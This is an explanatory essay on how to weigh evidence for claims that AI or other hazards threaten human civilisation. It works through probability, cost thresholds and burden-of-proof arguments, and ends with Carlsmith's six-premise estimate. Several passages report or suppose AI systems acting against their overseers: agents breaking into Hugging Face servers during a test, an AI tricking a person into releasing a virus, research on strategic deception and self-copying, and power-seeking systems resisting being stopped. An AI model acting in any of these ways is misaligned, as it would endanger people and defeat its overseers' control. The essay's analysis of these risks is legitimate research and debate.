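# Evidence standards for claims that human civilisation is at stake

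## What the claim says and why it is hard to test

To claim that human civilisation is at stake is to say that some technology, weapon or natural hazard could kill most or all people, or do damage from which humanity would never recover. Scientists and campaigners have made such claims about nuclear war, engineered diseases and asteroid impacts, and more recently about artificial intelligence. No such event has happened, so nobody can support the claim by counting past cases, as an insurer does with car accidents. Governments and companies still have to decide how to respond, and writers disagree about what evidence would be adequate.

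A dispute in September 2026 brought that disagreement to a very large audience. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model absorbs large amounts of data. In posts on X, which International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us All by 2030* quotes at length, he accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend, replied that Coxon was correct. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes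 Hubinger's own estimate as ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the most capable people.

The two men had made different claims. Coxon's line about the end of the decade was testimony about what his colleagues think, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepted it as such. Marcus took Hubinger's reply as corroboration, though he doubted that people at these companies know much about how the world works outside their own field. Hubinger's 10% was an estimate about the world, which could be wrong even if a hundred colleagues shared it. Press accounts soon confused the two claims. L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité* credits the 10% to Coxon. Both men feared systems that do not exist yet, and said that existing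 models pose little or no danger of extinction.

Critics asked what the number was based on. Jake Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no field has a record of predicting one. A listener who hears "10%" from the head of an alignment team will therefore mistake a personal judgement for an expert measurement. Marcus complained that he had never seen a careful explanation of how superintelligence plus a motive would lead to the death of every human being. In a CNN report carried by Scripps News, Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, said that legislation needs a chain of physical evidence, and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute asked for a claim that could in principle be disproved. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute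 and a leading proponent of the extinction warning, answered that the details are beside the point, because a system able to improve itself would find methods beyond human imagination. If Soares is right, the missing details are evidence neither for nor against the claim, and critics can still ask why anyone should expect such a system, or expect it to act that way.

Hubinger has grounds for worry, but they do not support a figure of 10% over 1% or 40%. In his essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he judged most current language models to be pretty well aligned. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he says the crucial difficulty is overseeing systems smarter than humans, which nobody has yet had to do. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning, told the BBC that nobody knows how to estimate the chance, but also that 10% seemed not unreasonable,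 according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). These remarks are consistent only if "not unreasonable" means something much weaker than "estimated". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people inside the laboratories can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

### Four outcomes that share a name

AI researchers call such figures p(doom), the probability of doom, but "doom" has no fixed meaning. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* points out that some people use it to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Similarly, "x-risk" usually abbreviates existential risk from any source, but the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, uses it only for extinction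 caused by AI.

Four outcomes need separate names. A global catastrophe seriously harms people across the world, whether or not civilisation survives it. Civilisational collapse is the loss, over most of the world, of the institutions, trade and technology that sustain large societies. Extinction is the death of every human being. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects.

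Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, shows why extinction alone is too narrow a definition. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so only premature extinction can matter to a decision. Some futures without extinction also look about as bad, such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship that keeps most people in misery. These outcomes therefore can't be ranked simply by the number of deaths. Mikołaj Sienicki and Krzysztof Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a permanent loss of human influence over the future that might coincide with material prosperity. A drawback of the broader definition is that "prospects" involves a value judgement. Greaves notes that some philosophers doubt whether even early extinction would be enormously bad, and no observation will settle that question.

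The differences between these outcomes matter most when someone offers evidence. If researchers established that a certain engineered virus would reach every continent and kill one person in five, about 1.7 billion of the 8.3 billion people alive would die. That would be a global catastrophe, but civilisation would not necessarily collapse. Some 6.6 billion people would remain, with farms, power stations and libraries intact, and whether they could keep trade and government going would depend on who died, how quickly, and how the survivors behaved. Extinction would require the virus to reach every isolated population and to kill the people who resist infection. An existential catastrophe without extinction would require that the survivors and their descendants never rebuild. Greaves includes this condition in her example of a war or pandemic that humanity survives, which qualifies if advanced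 technological civilisation never re-emerges. Virologists could not learn whether survivors would rebuild by measuring the fatality rate more precisely. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same distinction for AI, where showing that a system could cause severe disruption is a weaker result than showing that it could end the species.

### What a complete claim has to state

Besides the outcome, a claim that anyone could test must state a cause, a period and the conditions under which it holds.

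It can be unclear whether AI counts as the cause of a catastrophe. "AI kills all humans" might describe a terrorist who uses a model to design a pathogen, or a system that escapes its developers and acts on its own. It might also describe a nuclear war that began with a computer's error. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher who works on nuclear risk, told CNN that in such cases the material danger still lies in the weapons. Two forecasters could agree about every event in that war but classify its cause differently, and so report different probabilities that AI kills all humans.

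Leaving out or changing the period alters the claim more than a casual reader would guess. Hubinger spoke of a decade, but the Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) attached the same 10% to 2030, about four years away. If the danger were spread evenly, 10% over ten years would be about 1% a year, or about 4% by 2030. A 10% chance over four years implies about 2.6% a year, two and a half times the annual danger implied by Hubinger's lower bound. He probably does not think the danger is spread evenly, since he expects it from systems still to come, which would make the figure for 2030 lower still. The period and the outcome can also change together. Coxon's first posts concerned death by the end of the decade, but he later told the Wall Street Journal that things could be "out of control" by the end of the following year. Loss of control in 2027 is a different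 claim from extinction by 2030, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the other.

Forecasts can also depend on conditions, which are not always stated. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that September, gave an undated warning that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and then most people could die. Hubinger's dated figure comes without a condition, so it could mean 10% if the companies carry on as they are, or an average over everything governments might do, including a halt. Someone who sees a 20% chance of extinction if development goes on unchecked, an even chance that it does, and no danger otherwise will report 10% overall. But a government deciding whether to intervene needs the 20%. Conditions also affect what would count against the claim. If a warning holds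 only "if nothing is done" and somebody then does something, survival doesn't refute it.

A claim about human extinction can depend entirely on a condition mentioned only in passing. William Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that?*, write that a single gallon of anthrax, if suitably distributed, could end human life on earth. Even if a gallon holds enough lethal doses for everyone alive, somebody would have to deliver one to each of eight billion people, so the number of doses is almost no help in estimating the probability of extinction.

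With the missing details added, Hubinger's claim might be that if companies keep developing AI at the present pace and no government restrains them, there is more than a 10% chance that AI systems acting against their developers' wishes will kill everyone by September 2036. He may not have meant exactly that, but this version is specific enough for a critic to say which part is wrong.

### Why the usual tests fail

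Two familiar ways to estimate a probability are to calculate it from known rules and to count past cases, and HuffPost Greece's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη θα μας αφανίσει;* has an example of each. The chance of winning some prize in the British National Lottery is 1 in 4.9, which follows from the rules of the game. The average person's chance of dying on the roads is about 0.01% a year, which is more than a million annual deaths divided by a population of eight billion. Extinction by AI has no known rules to calculate from and no past cases to count. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, that an insurer can look up past accidents among similar drivers, but nobody has a set of similar extinctions to look up. They concede that this is a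 matter of degree, since no two drivers are quite alike either.

Extinction forecasts also can't be checked by repetition. When a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about ten of them, and anyone can count. A forecast of extinction gets only one trial, and if it is correct, nobody will be left to record the result. The psychologist Philip Tetlock held political forecasters accountable by requiring an objective measure and a deadline, and then waiting. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) notes that setting a deadline and waiting is not wholly satisfactory when the prediction is that everyone will die.

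The same problem applies to existential catastrophes that leave survivors. Greaves imagines an observer writing shortly after a dictatorship has taken over the world. The observer can see the takeover but cannot know that it is permanent, which is what would make it an existential catastrophe.

One partial remedy is to ask about smaller losses. Harford describes a project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters predict harms from AI ranging from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of the world's population. People will be able to observe the smaller harms and score the forecasts. It is unclear how far a good record on accidents that kill a thousand people transfers to extinction, because the two may have different causes.

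### Reasoning without a track record

When trials aren't available, people who want a quantitative answer usually use Bayesian reasoning, a method for revising a probability as evidence comes in. It needs a prior, which is the probability given to a claim before a piece of evidence is considered. It also needs a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

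Take an earth dam, with invented figures. Engineers have inspected a thousand dams of one type and found serious internal erosion in 20, so the prior for the next dam is 2%. An inspector then sees muddy water seeping out at its foot. Records show muddy seepage at 60% of eroding dams and at 5% of sound ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 60 ÷ 5 = 12. The rule for combining the inputs is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

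The odds of erosion before the inspection were 20 to 980. Multiplying them by the ratio of 12 gives 240 to 980, a probability of about 20%. Counting the dams directly gives the same answer. Among the thousand dams, 12 eroding ones and 49 sound ones leak mud, so 12 of the 61 leaking dams are eroding. The seepage is strong evidence of erosion, but the dam is still probably sound. If muddy water were equally common at both kinds of dam, the ratio would be 1 and the inspector would learn nothing from seeing it.

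Now suppose the dam has a new design with no records. One engineer starts at 0.1% and another at 20%. They agree on the ratio of 12, apply it correctly, and end at about 1% and 75%. In practice they would have to guess the ratio too, since nobody has watched a dam of this design erode.

Numbers of this sort are subjective probabilities, which express how strongly a person expects something, whatever the grounds. Gold says the AI figures are built mostly from priors and judgement. He accepts that such numbers can help people compare and revise their beliefs, but he objects to announcing them to a public that will mistake them for measurements. A political scientist writing in Hegemon's *We're all going to die?* is more tolerant, and accepts the percentages as long as everyone understands that they express confidence and are not lottery odds. This view has some merit, because percentages let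 people locate their disagreements in a way that "AI is very dangerous" does not. A person at 10% and a person at 0.1% must differ over a prior or over the weight of some piece of evidence, and each can ask the other which it is.

Waiting ten years, however, will do little to show whose estimate is better. The first person gave humanity a 90% chance of being alive in 2036, and the second gave it 99.9%. If humanity is alive then, the likelihood ratio is 1.11 in favour of the second, so an onlooker who had thought the two equally credible would move only to about 53% in the second's favour.

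People who make or dispute these claims therefore draw on other kinds of support. They cite incidents, such as one in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Coxon called such events warning shots. They construct scenarios, as Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project did when he described an AI tricking a person into making and releasing a virus. They look to history, although people can only study a past that left survivors. They do calculations, which work best for physical hazards. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that theory and past observation together give a usable probability for asteroid impacts. They also appeal to expert judgement, such as Hubinger's 10%.

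Different kinds of evidence enter a probability estimate at different points. History and calculation mostly help to set a prior. An incident changes the estimate only if it would have been more or less likely if the claim were false. A scenario is harder to place because nobody has observed the events it describes. An expert's figure already combines all the other kinds of evidence, in proportions the expert may not be able to report.

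## Deciding how much evidence to ask for

People who argue over Hubinger's 10% often disagree both about how probable the catastrophe is and about how probable it would have to be before anyone should act on it. Families leave a building when the fire alarm sounds, even though most alarms are false, and nobody thinks they are claiming that there is a fire.

In law, the burden of proof is the duty to supply evidence, which falls on one side of a dispute. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before a claim is accepted or acted on. Acting on a claim can require weaker evidence than believing it. *Position* (2026), which argues for stronger evidence in research on misbehaving AI models, accepts that preliminary findings can justify monitoring, further study and incident reporting, but objects to researchers describing uncertain evidence as settled. For example, a few suggestive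 experiments could lead a minister to fund a study of whether AI might cause human extinction, but the scientists who ran the experiments would still have to say that their results were uncertain.

The quality of the evidence for a risk is separate from the risk's probability. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties, such as strategic deception and self-copying, that could help an AI system escape human control. They rated loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence leans towards the risk but has serious flaws, mainly because it comes from artificial tests. They gave no probability, so the phrase does not mean "unlikely". Two people can both put a risk at 1%, one from a thousand records and the other from a hunch. The person with the hunch has more reason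 to pay for research, because a modest finding could change her estimate a lot.

### The threshold for acting

The simplest rule compares what a precaution costs with the loss it can be expected to prevent. Let *p* be the probability of the catastrophe if nobody acts, *L* the loss it would cause, and *C* the cost of a precaution that would certainly prevent it. Without the precaution the expected loss is *p* × *L*, so the precaution is worth buying when

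*p* × *L* > *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* ÷ *L*

Few precautions work perfectly. If one removes only a fraction *f* of the expected loss, the threshold rises to *C* ÷ (*f* × *L*).

After seeing muddy water, the two engineers at the dam of a new design put the probability of erosion at about 1% and 75%. Suppose that an eroding dam will burst within the year and do £500 million of damage. Gauges and a siren would cost £500,000 and avert a fifth of the loss by giving people time to move themselves and their property. They are worth installing if the probability of erosion is above 0.5 ÷ (0.2 × 500), or 0.5%. Draining the reservoir would cost £50 million and prevent all the damage, so its threshold is 50 ÷ 500, or 10%. Both engineers should want the gauges and siren, since both estimates are above 0.5%. Only the decision about draining depends on which engineer is right, because 10% lies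 between their estimates.

The same calculation works for extinction, again with invented figures. If we value each of the 8.3 billion people alive at $1 million and ignore future generations, the loss is $8.3 quadrillion. A scheme that makes companies report dangerous incidents might cost $1 billion and remove a hundredth of the risk. It would pay for itself if the probability of extinction were above about 1 in 83,000. A ten-year worldwide halt to AI development might cost $20 trillion and remove half the risk, which gives a threshold of about 0.5%. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should therefore support both measures, while someone who puts it at 0.1% should support the reporting scheme and oppose the halt.

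Public argument concentrates on *p* and *L* and tends to neglect *f*, although a precaution can make a danger worse. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. If they are right, *f* is negative, so no probability of catastrophe could justify the restriction, and a larger *L* would strengthen the case against it. A large threatened loss therefore supports a measure only if there is reason to think the measure would reduce the risk.

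Some critics distrust the whole calculation. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* (September 2026) argues that once extinction is on one side of the calculation, almost any sacrifice on the other becomes tolerable. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk would imply vastly more spending and perhaps an end to AI development. They are right about the arithmetic, since 1% is twice the threshold for the halt in the example. They conclude that nobody should use a number in such a calculation without a method for arriving at it. But a government that doesn't do the calculation still has to choose, and if it leaves developers alone, it is acting as though the risk were below the threshold.

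### Big bang, low bar

The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, gives the best-known argument for asking for little evidence. He argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. In the terms above, the threshold falls as *L* grows. Price thought that educated people forget this because they have no slogan for it like "correlation is not causation", so he offered his title as one.

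His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had affected the O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals, had warned his managers six months earlier that a failure could kill people. The day before the launch, with temperatures forecast to be below freezing, he and his colleagues argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Thiokol's managers at first agreed and recommended a delay, but they overruled their engineers after NASA officials said they were appalled and one asked whether he was supposed to wait until April.

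NASA's management told the inquiry that it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put it at about 1 in 100. Challenger had already flown safely nine times, as Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, but those flights couldn't show who was right. Nine safe flights in a row were almost certain if the risk per launch was 1 in 100,000, and still had a 91% chance of happening if it was 1 in 100. The likelihood ratio in favour of the managers' figure is therefore only about 1.1, which is very weak evidence. Waiting for warmer weather would have done little harm compared with losing the shuttle and its crew, so the engineers needed to show only a modest chance that the seals would fail, not that they probably would.

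The comparison with AI is weaker in some respects, as Price admits. Boisjoly and his colleagues knew the system because they had designed it, whereas nobody has built the AI that people fear. NASA also had committees to weigh such warnings, but in 2023 Price saw no equivalent for AI. He doesn't discuss the harm done by waiting, which matters just as much for the threshold. Delaying a launch does far less harm than halting a technology that might cure diseases.

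Price bases his acceptable level of risk on commercial aviation. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, there is roughly one accident in 10 million flights, which he offers as a very crude upper limit for AI that could threaten the species. But the aviation figure is a rate per flight, and he does not say whether the limit for AI applies to a year, a century or each new model. If it applies to a year, a risk of 1 in 10 million carries an expected loss of $830 million a year on the valuation used above. That would justify a good deal of research but not come near to justifying the halt, so a risk can be high enough to take seriously and still be far too low to warrant an expensive response.

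Price was reacting to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and called the warnings "fearmongering narratives". His first reply, written with the historian Matthew Connelly, was *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly 2023), which borrowed two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency departments give heart tests to many healthy people with mild chest pain, because sending home someone with a life-threatening condition is so much worse than an unnecessary test. Criminal courts prefer the opposite error, accepting some mistaken acquittals to avoid mistaken convictions. In both cases, people set the burden of proof by asking which error would do more harm.

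Price and Connelly concluded from this that anyone with influence over the debate has to weigh the consequences of being wrong. They argued that this duty fell on bodies such as *Nature* until AI had safety institutions of its own. They took no side on whether the risk was real, but objected that the journal's editors could not have had the expertise to rule it out with the certainty that such stakes require.

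That argument is good against dismissing the risk, but weaker against the editorial's other point, that attention should go to the harms AI already causes. Price and Connelly reply that people can worry about two things at once. In his later paper, Price adds that time and money are finite and proposes studying long-term and short-term risks together. Price and Connelly also don't discuss a limit of the hospital example. Doctors order a heart test on slight suspicion because it is nearly harmless, but they would not open the patient's chest on the same suspicion.

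### What a government owes the people it restricts

In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on the forecaster. They argue that someone who offers odds on a horse race doesn't have to justify them, but a policymaker who acts on a forecaster's probability must be able to explain it to the public, and the forecaster has to supply that explanation. They appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The principle matters most when a policy places heavy and unequal burdens on people. Their example is a restriction on open models, which anyone can download and modify. A government would have to persuade the people who benefit from such models to give them up to avoid a speculative future danger.

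Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to companies using forecasts for their own decisions. But they think people who want restrictive policies must justify their probabilities, including against the suspicion that the numbers are too high. For that reason, they say little about why forecasters might guess too low.

The threshold formula leaves this consideration out. It gives the same answer for a 10% estimate backed by reasons as for one without any, though a citizen has grounds to obey a law based on the first and to resent a law based on the second. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly argues that political concern about AI's existential risks needs an argument as strong as the concern. Britain held an international summit on these risks in 2023, and the California legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, aimed largely at them. The paper disputes one of the two most common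 arguments for this concern.

The AI Futures Project, which expects superintelligence within years, replied that the legitimacy principle would rule out too much. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that AI will entrench discrimination, and reasonable people disagree about that as well. The two could answer that people can document discrimination case by case. That would replace a test of whether a belief is controversial with a test of whether others can check it, which seems better. But a company that builds a dangerous system also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, and they can ask for a justification too. If reasonable people disagree about whether the system is safe, it is not obvious that the company's freedom should come first.

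Price's argument and Narayanan and Kapoor's conflict less than they appear to, because Price addresses what anyone may ignore and Narayanan and Kapoor address what a government may compel. A government could satisfy both by investigating the danger and adopting measures that would do some good even if the danger proved negligible, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. They do conflict over measures that are both expensive and compulsory. A minister who believed the 10% would order the halt because the arithmetic supports it, while Narayanan and Kapoor would refuse until someone gave grounds for the number that a sceptic could examine.

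### Who decides what is extraordinary

Many sceptics rely on the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of a book by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, applies it to their thesis that superintelligent machines would kill everyone. Homeland Security Newswire applies it to a warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a swarm of AI agents might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks the arguments of well-known figures into premises, lists the maxim among the premises that the investor Marc Andreessen states openly. It also lists a premise he leaves unstated, that claims about AI destroying humanity are extraordinary.

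An extraordinary claim is one with a very low prior probability, and extraordinary evidence is evidence with a very high likelihood ratio. Suppose a government will order the halt if the probability of extinction reaches 0.5%. If its prior is 1 in a million, it needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 5,000, but if its prior is 1 in 1,000, it needs a ratio of only about 5. If its prior is 1%, it needs no further evidence. The maxim is sound because it follows from the rule for combining odds, but anyone who invokes it still has to explain where the low prior comes from.

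Counting past cases will not give a prior probability that both sides accept. Scott Alexander counts them in two ways in his Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. Humanity has made perhaps a hundred major inventions since it took up farming and has survived them all, so the rate at which inventions kill everyone looks like zero. But by his count, more intelligent successors have replaced earlier human species about a dozen times, and the earlier species died out every time, which suggests a rate near 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI extinction has no suitable class of past cases, so they can't use one to show that the claim is extraordinary either.

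"Extraordinary" is also ambiguous, since everyone's death would be an enormous event but not necessarily an improbable one. Homeland Security Newswire warns that the severity of an outcome is little guide to its probability, and this holds for sceptics as much as for alarmists. The difficulty of killing everyone is a better reason to give extinction a low prior. That reason applies much less to Amodei's warning of a takeover of part of the internet, which has a much higher prior because criminals have been taking over large numbers of computers for decades.

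A claim sometimes seems extraordinary because of the remedy proposed for it. According to Reason, Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to criminalise AI research, forbid anyone to own more than eight advanced chips without oversight, and destroy rogue data centres by air strike if necessary, even at the risk of nuclear war. Measures this drastic are a good reason to demand a high probability that the claim is true before acting, but not to assign it a low probability at the outset. A person could find the claim quite plausible and still want very strong evidence before supporting air strikes.

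No neutral party can set the prior, but the people in a dispute may not need one if they can work out which priors would change the decision. If they agree that the evidence has a likelihood ratio of about 5, the halt passes only if the prior is above 1 in 1,000. They then have to agree only on whether the prior should be above or below that threshold, which is easier than agreeing on a number.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

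People can exploit a rule that lets a large enough loss justify action, however improbable that loss is. In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward in return. You doubt him, so he promises more. However small a chance you give him of telling the truth, some promised reward is large enough to outweigh losing the wallet. The name comes from Pascal's wager, which holds that even a minute chance that God exists makes belief rational because the loss from unbelief would be infinite. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in arguments that count every life that extinction would prevent, since these make existential risk everyone's top priority at all times.

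Price raises the objection to his own argument by imagining a NASA official who asks whether the engineers ever want to launch. He calls the point reasonable and says any practical answer must rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. But he thinks the objection hardly applies to AI, because the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny.

The reply depends on how reliable those probabilities are. A mugger can claim a 10% chance as easily as a chance of one in a billion. Hubinger differs from a mugger because he works on the problem and has seen evidence, but Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone knows enough to answer this question. If they are right, a high estimate from an expert doesn't distinguish the AI case from the mugger's. Price has a stronger argument when he says that people should ask who is giving the warning and what they know.

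Two further limits help. The first is to cap the loss. If only people now alive count, the threshold for the halt stays near 0.5%, far above any probability a mugger could honestly offer. If counting future generations makes the loss a million times larger, the threshold drops to about 1 in 200 million, and almost any story will pass. The second is to treat remote possibilities on both sides alike. A halt might itself lead to extinction, perhaps by delaying a defence against a future pandemic, and that small chance is multiplied by the same enormous loss. When both chances are guesses, the total can come out for or against the halt.

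### Acting early or acting late

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, because AI systems change quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Those who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. An earlier edition of the report, quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), warned that a sudden leap in AI capabilities could make mitigation impossible by the time the evidence arrived.

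Companies have already faced a version of the dilemma. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models might help novices make biological weapons, and released them with extra safeguards. The developers accepted a burden of proof that critics usually place on the people giving the warning, because they added the safeguards without requiring anyone to show that the models were dangerous. The safeguards cost them far less than cancelling the release would have.

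Casper and colleagues start from how burdensome a response is and draw a broader distinction, between rules about what developers may do with their systems and rules about how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is the first kind of rule and a required nutrition label is the second. They argue that poor scientific understanding can be a reason to postpone bans but is a reason to hurry with labels, because labels produce the missing information. Their 15 proposals for AI include registering advanced models, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. They concede that such rules impose burdens and could lead to stricter ones, but reply that stricter rules would follow only if the information persuaded somebody.

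Casper and colleagues also warn that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, as the tobacco and fossil fuel industries did. This history is a reason to check who is asking for more evidence, but it doesn't show that any particular request is unreasonable, and it includes only cases in which the warnings proved correct. Many people who want an evidence-based approach ask for a high standard only before highly committal policies, and Casper and colleagues say something similar about bans.

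A more serious difficulty is that strong evidence may never come. Uuk and colleagues observe that responsible researchers may be unable to test the most dangerous abilities realistically, because the test itself would be dangerous. They want regulators to adjust their expectations to the type of risk instead of applying one standard to all. That is reasonable when a regulator is deciding what to investigate, but using the same rule to decide what to believe would make claims easier to accept because they are hard to test. Uuk and colleagues guard against the worst abuse by insisting that not every imaginable risk deserves resources, because a society that tried to counter all of them would exhaust itself.

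In a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes and criticises, Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether it is really above zero and research might settle the matter. The asteroid YR4 was a speculative risk in early 2025, when astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor class a takeover by misaligned AI as speculative, but not nuclear war, because the uncertainty about nuclear war lies in how events will unfold.

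The AI Futures Project reads this as advice to give such risks low priority, and objects that the distinction is unsound. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war as well. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. Learning a fact that is now unknown, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan, could change those estimates as abruptly as a measurement changed the estimate for the asteroid. The project also recalls the beginning of March 2020, when the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the new coronavirus. One extrapolated the virus's growth, while the other wrongly expected the world to stay roughly as it was.

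One vivid case proves little, and the project mentions the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, which proved unfounded. The virus was also already spreading, and people could count the infections, while nobody can yet count anything comparable for an AI takeover. Still, the asteroid supports the project's conclusion better than it supports neglect, because astronomers kept measuring a speculative risk until they knew whether it was real.

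Much of this comes from a temptation to treat ignorance as reassurance. Alexander calls reasoning from "we have no idea what will happen" to "therefore it will be fine" the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. He was criticising Cowen, who had argued that nobody foresaw the effects of fire or the printing press, that extinction by AI is just one distant possibility among many, and that society should go ahead with AI. Alexander gives the example of astronomers seeing an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth. Human extinction might be only one of a hundred outcomes we could list, but that would not make its probability 1%, because the outcomes need not be equally likely.

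Knowing nothing about a claim doesn't justify giving it either a low or a high probability. Astral Codex Ten says you should give such a claim 50%, but that number depends on dividing the future into two outcomes, "AI kills everyone" and "AI does not", which is as arbitrary as dividing it into a hundred.

Uncertainty about the size of the risk also casts doubt on confident claims about remedies. A reader's comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asks how they can know that restrictions would increase the danger if nobody can estimate it. The same reader accepts their preference for policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but suggests that those policies should also help if the risk is high. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection would plausibly help in both cases. A worldwide halt would not help if the risk is negligible, and doing nothing would not help if it is high,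 so anyone who recommends either has to give some reason for thinking the risk lies on one side of the threshold.

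## Breaking the claim into steps

One way to find out whether a risk lies above or below a threshold is to split the claim into steps that must all happen, and to ask how probable each step is if the earlier ones have happened. The leaking dam from the first section had about a 20% chance of serious erosion. Suppose that half of all eroding dams burst within a year, and that 60% of the floods reach the town below. The chance that erosion will flood the town this year is then 20% × 50% × 60%, or 6%. For any three steps A, B and C, the rule is

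P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B)

The probability of each step should be estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose a dam has two floodgates, and each jams in one flood out of ten. A flood with enough debris to jam one gate may also jam the second gate half the time. The chance that both jam is then 10% × 50%, or 5%, rather than the 1% found by multiplying 10% by 10%.

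### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known application of this method to AI is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith started from the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. An AI system that plans ahead may therefore try to gain money, computers or influence, and it will resist attempts to stop it if its goals conflict with ours. He was concerned with systems that make and carry out plans, understand how having power would affect those plans, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. He then gave each of six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

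| By 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
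| 5. This grows until roughly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the product to 5%, and said he would add perhaps a percentage point or two for similar catastrophes that did not fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. His note gives no new figures for the premises, so a reader can't tell which ones he had changed his mind about. Someone who treated the first two premises as certain would get 9.9% from his other four numbers, without being any more pessimistic about how AI systems will behave.

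Breaking an argument into steps like this shows where it is most vulnerable. Raising the probability of the sixth premise to 100% would barely change the total, but doubling that of the fifth would double it. A good objection to one premise can also be enough to undermine the conclusion. If the fifth premise deserved 1%, the total would fall to about 0.13% even if Carlsmith was right about the other premises.

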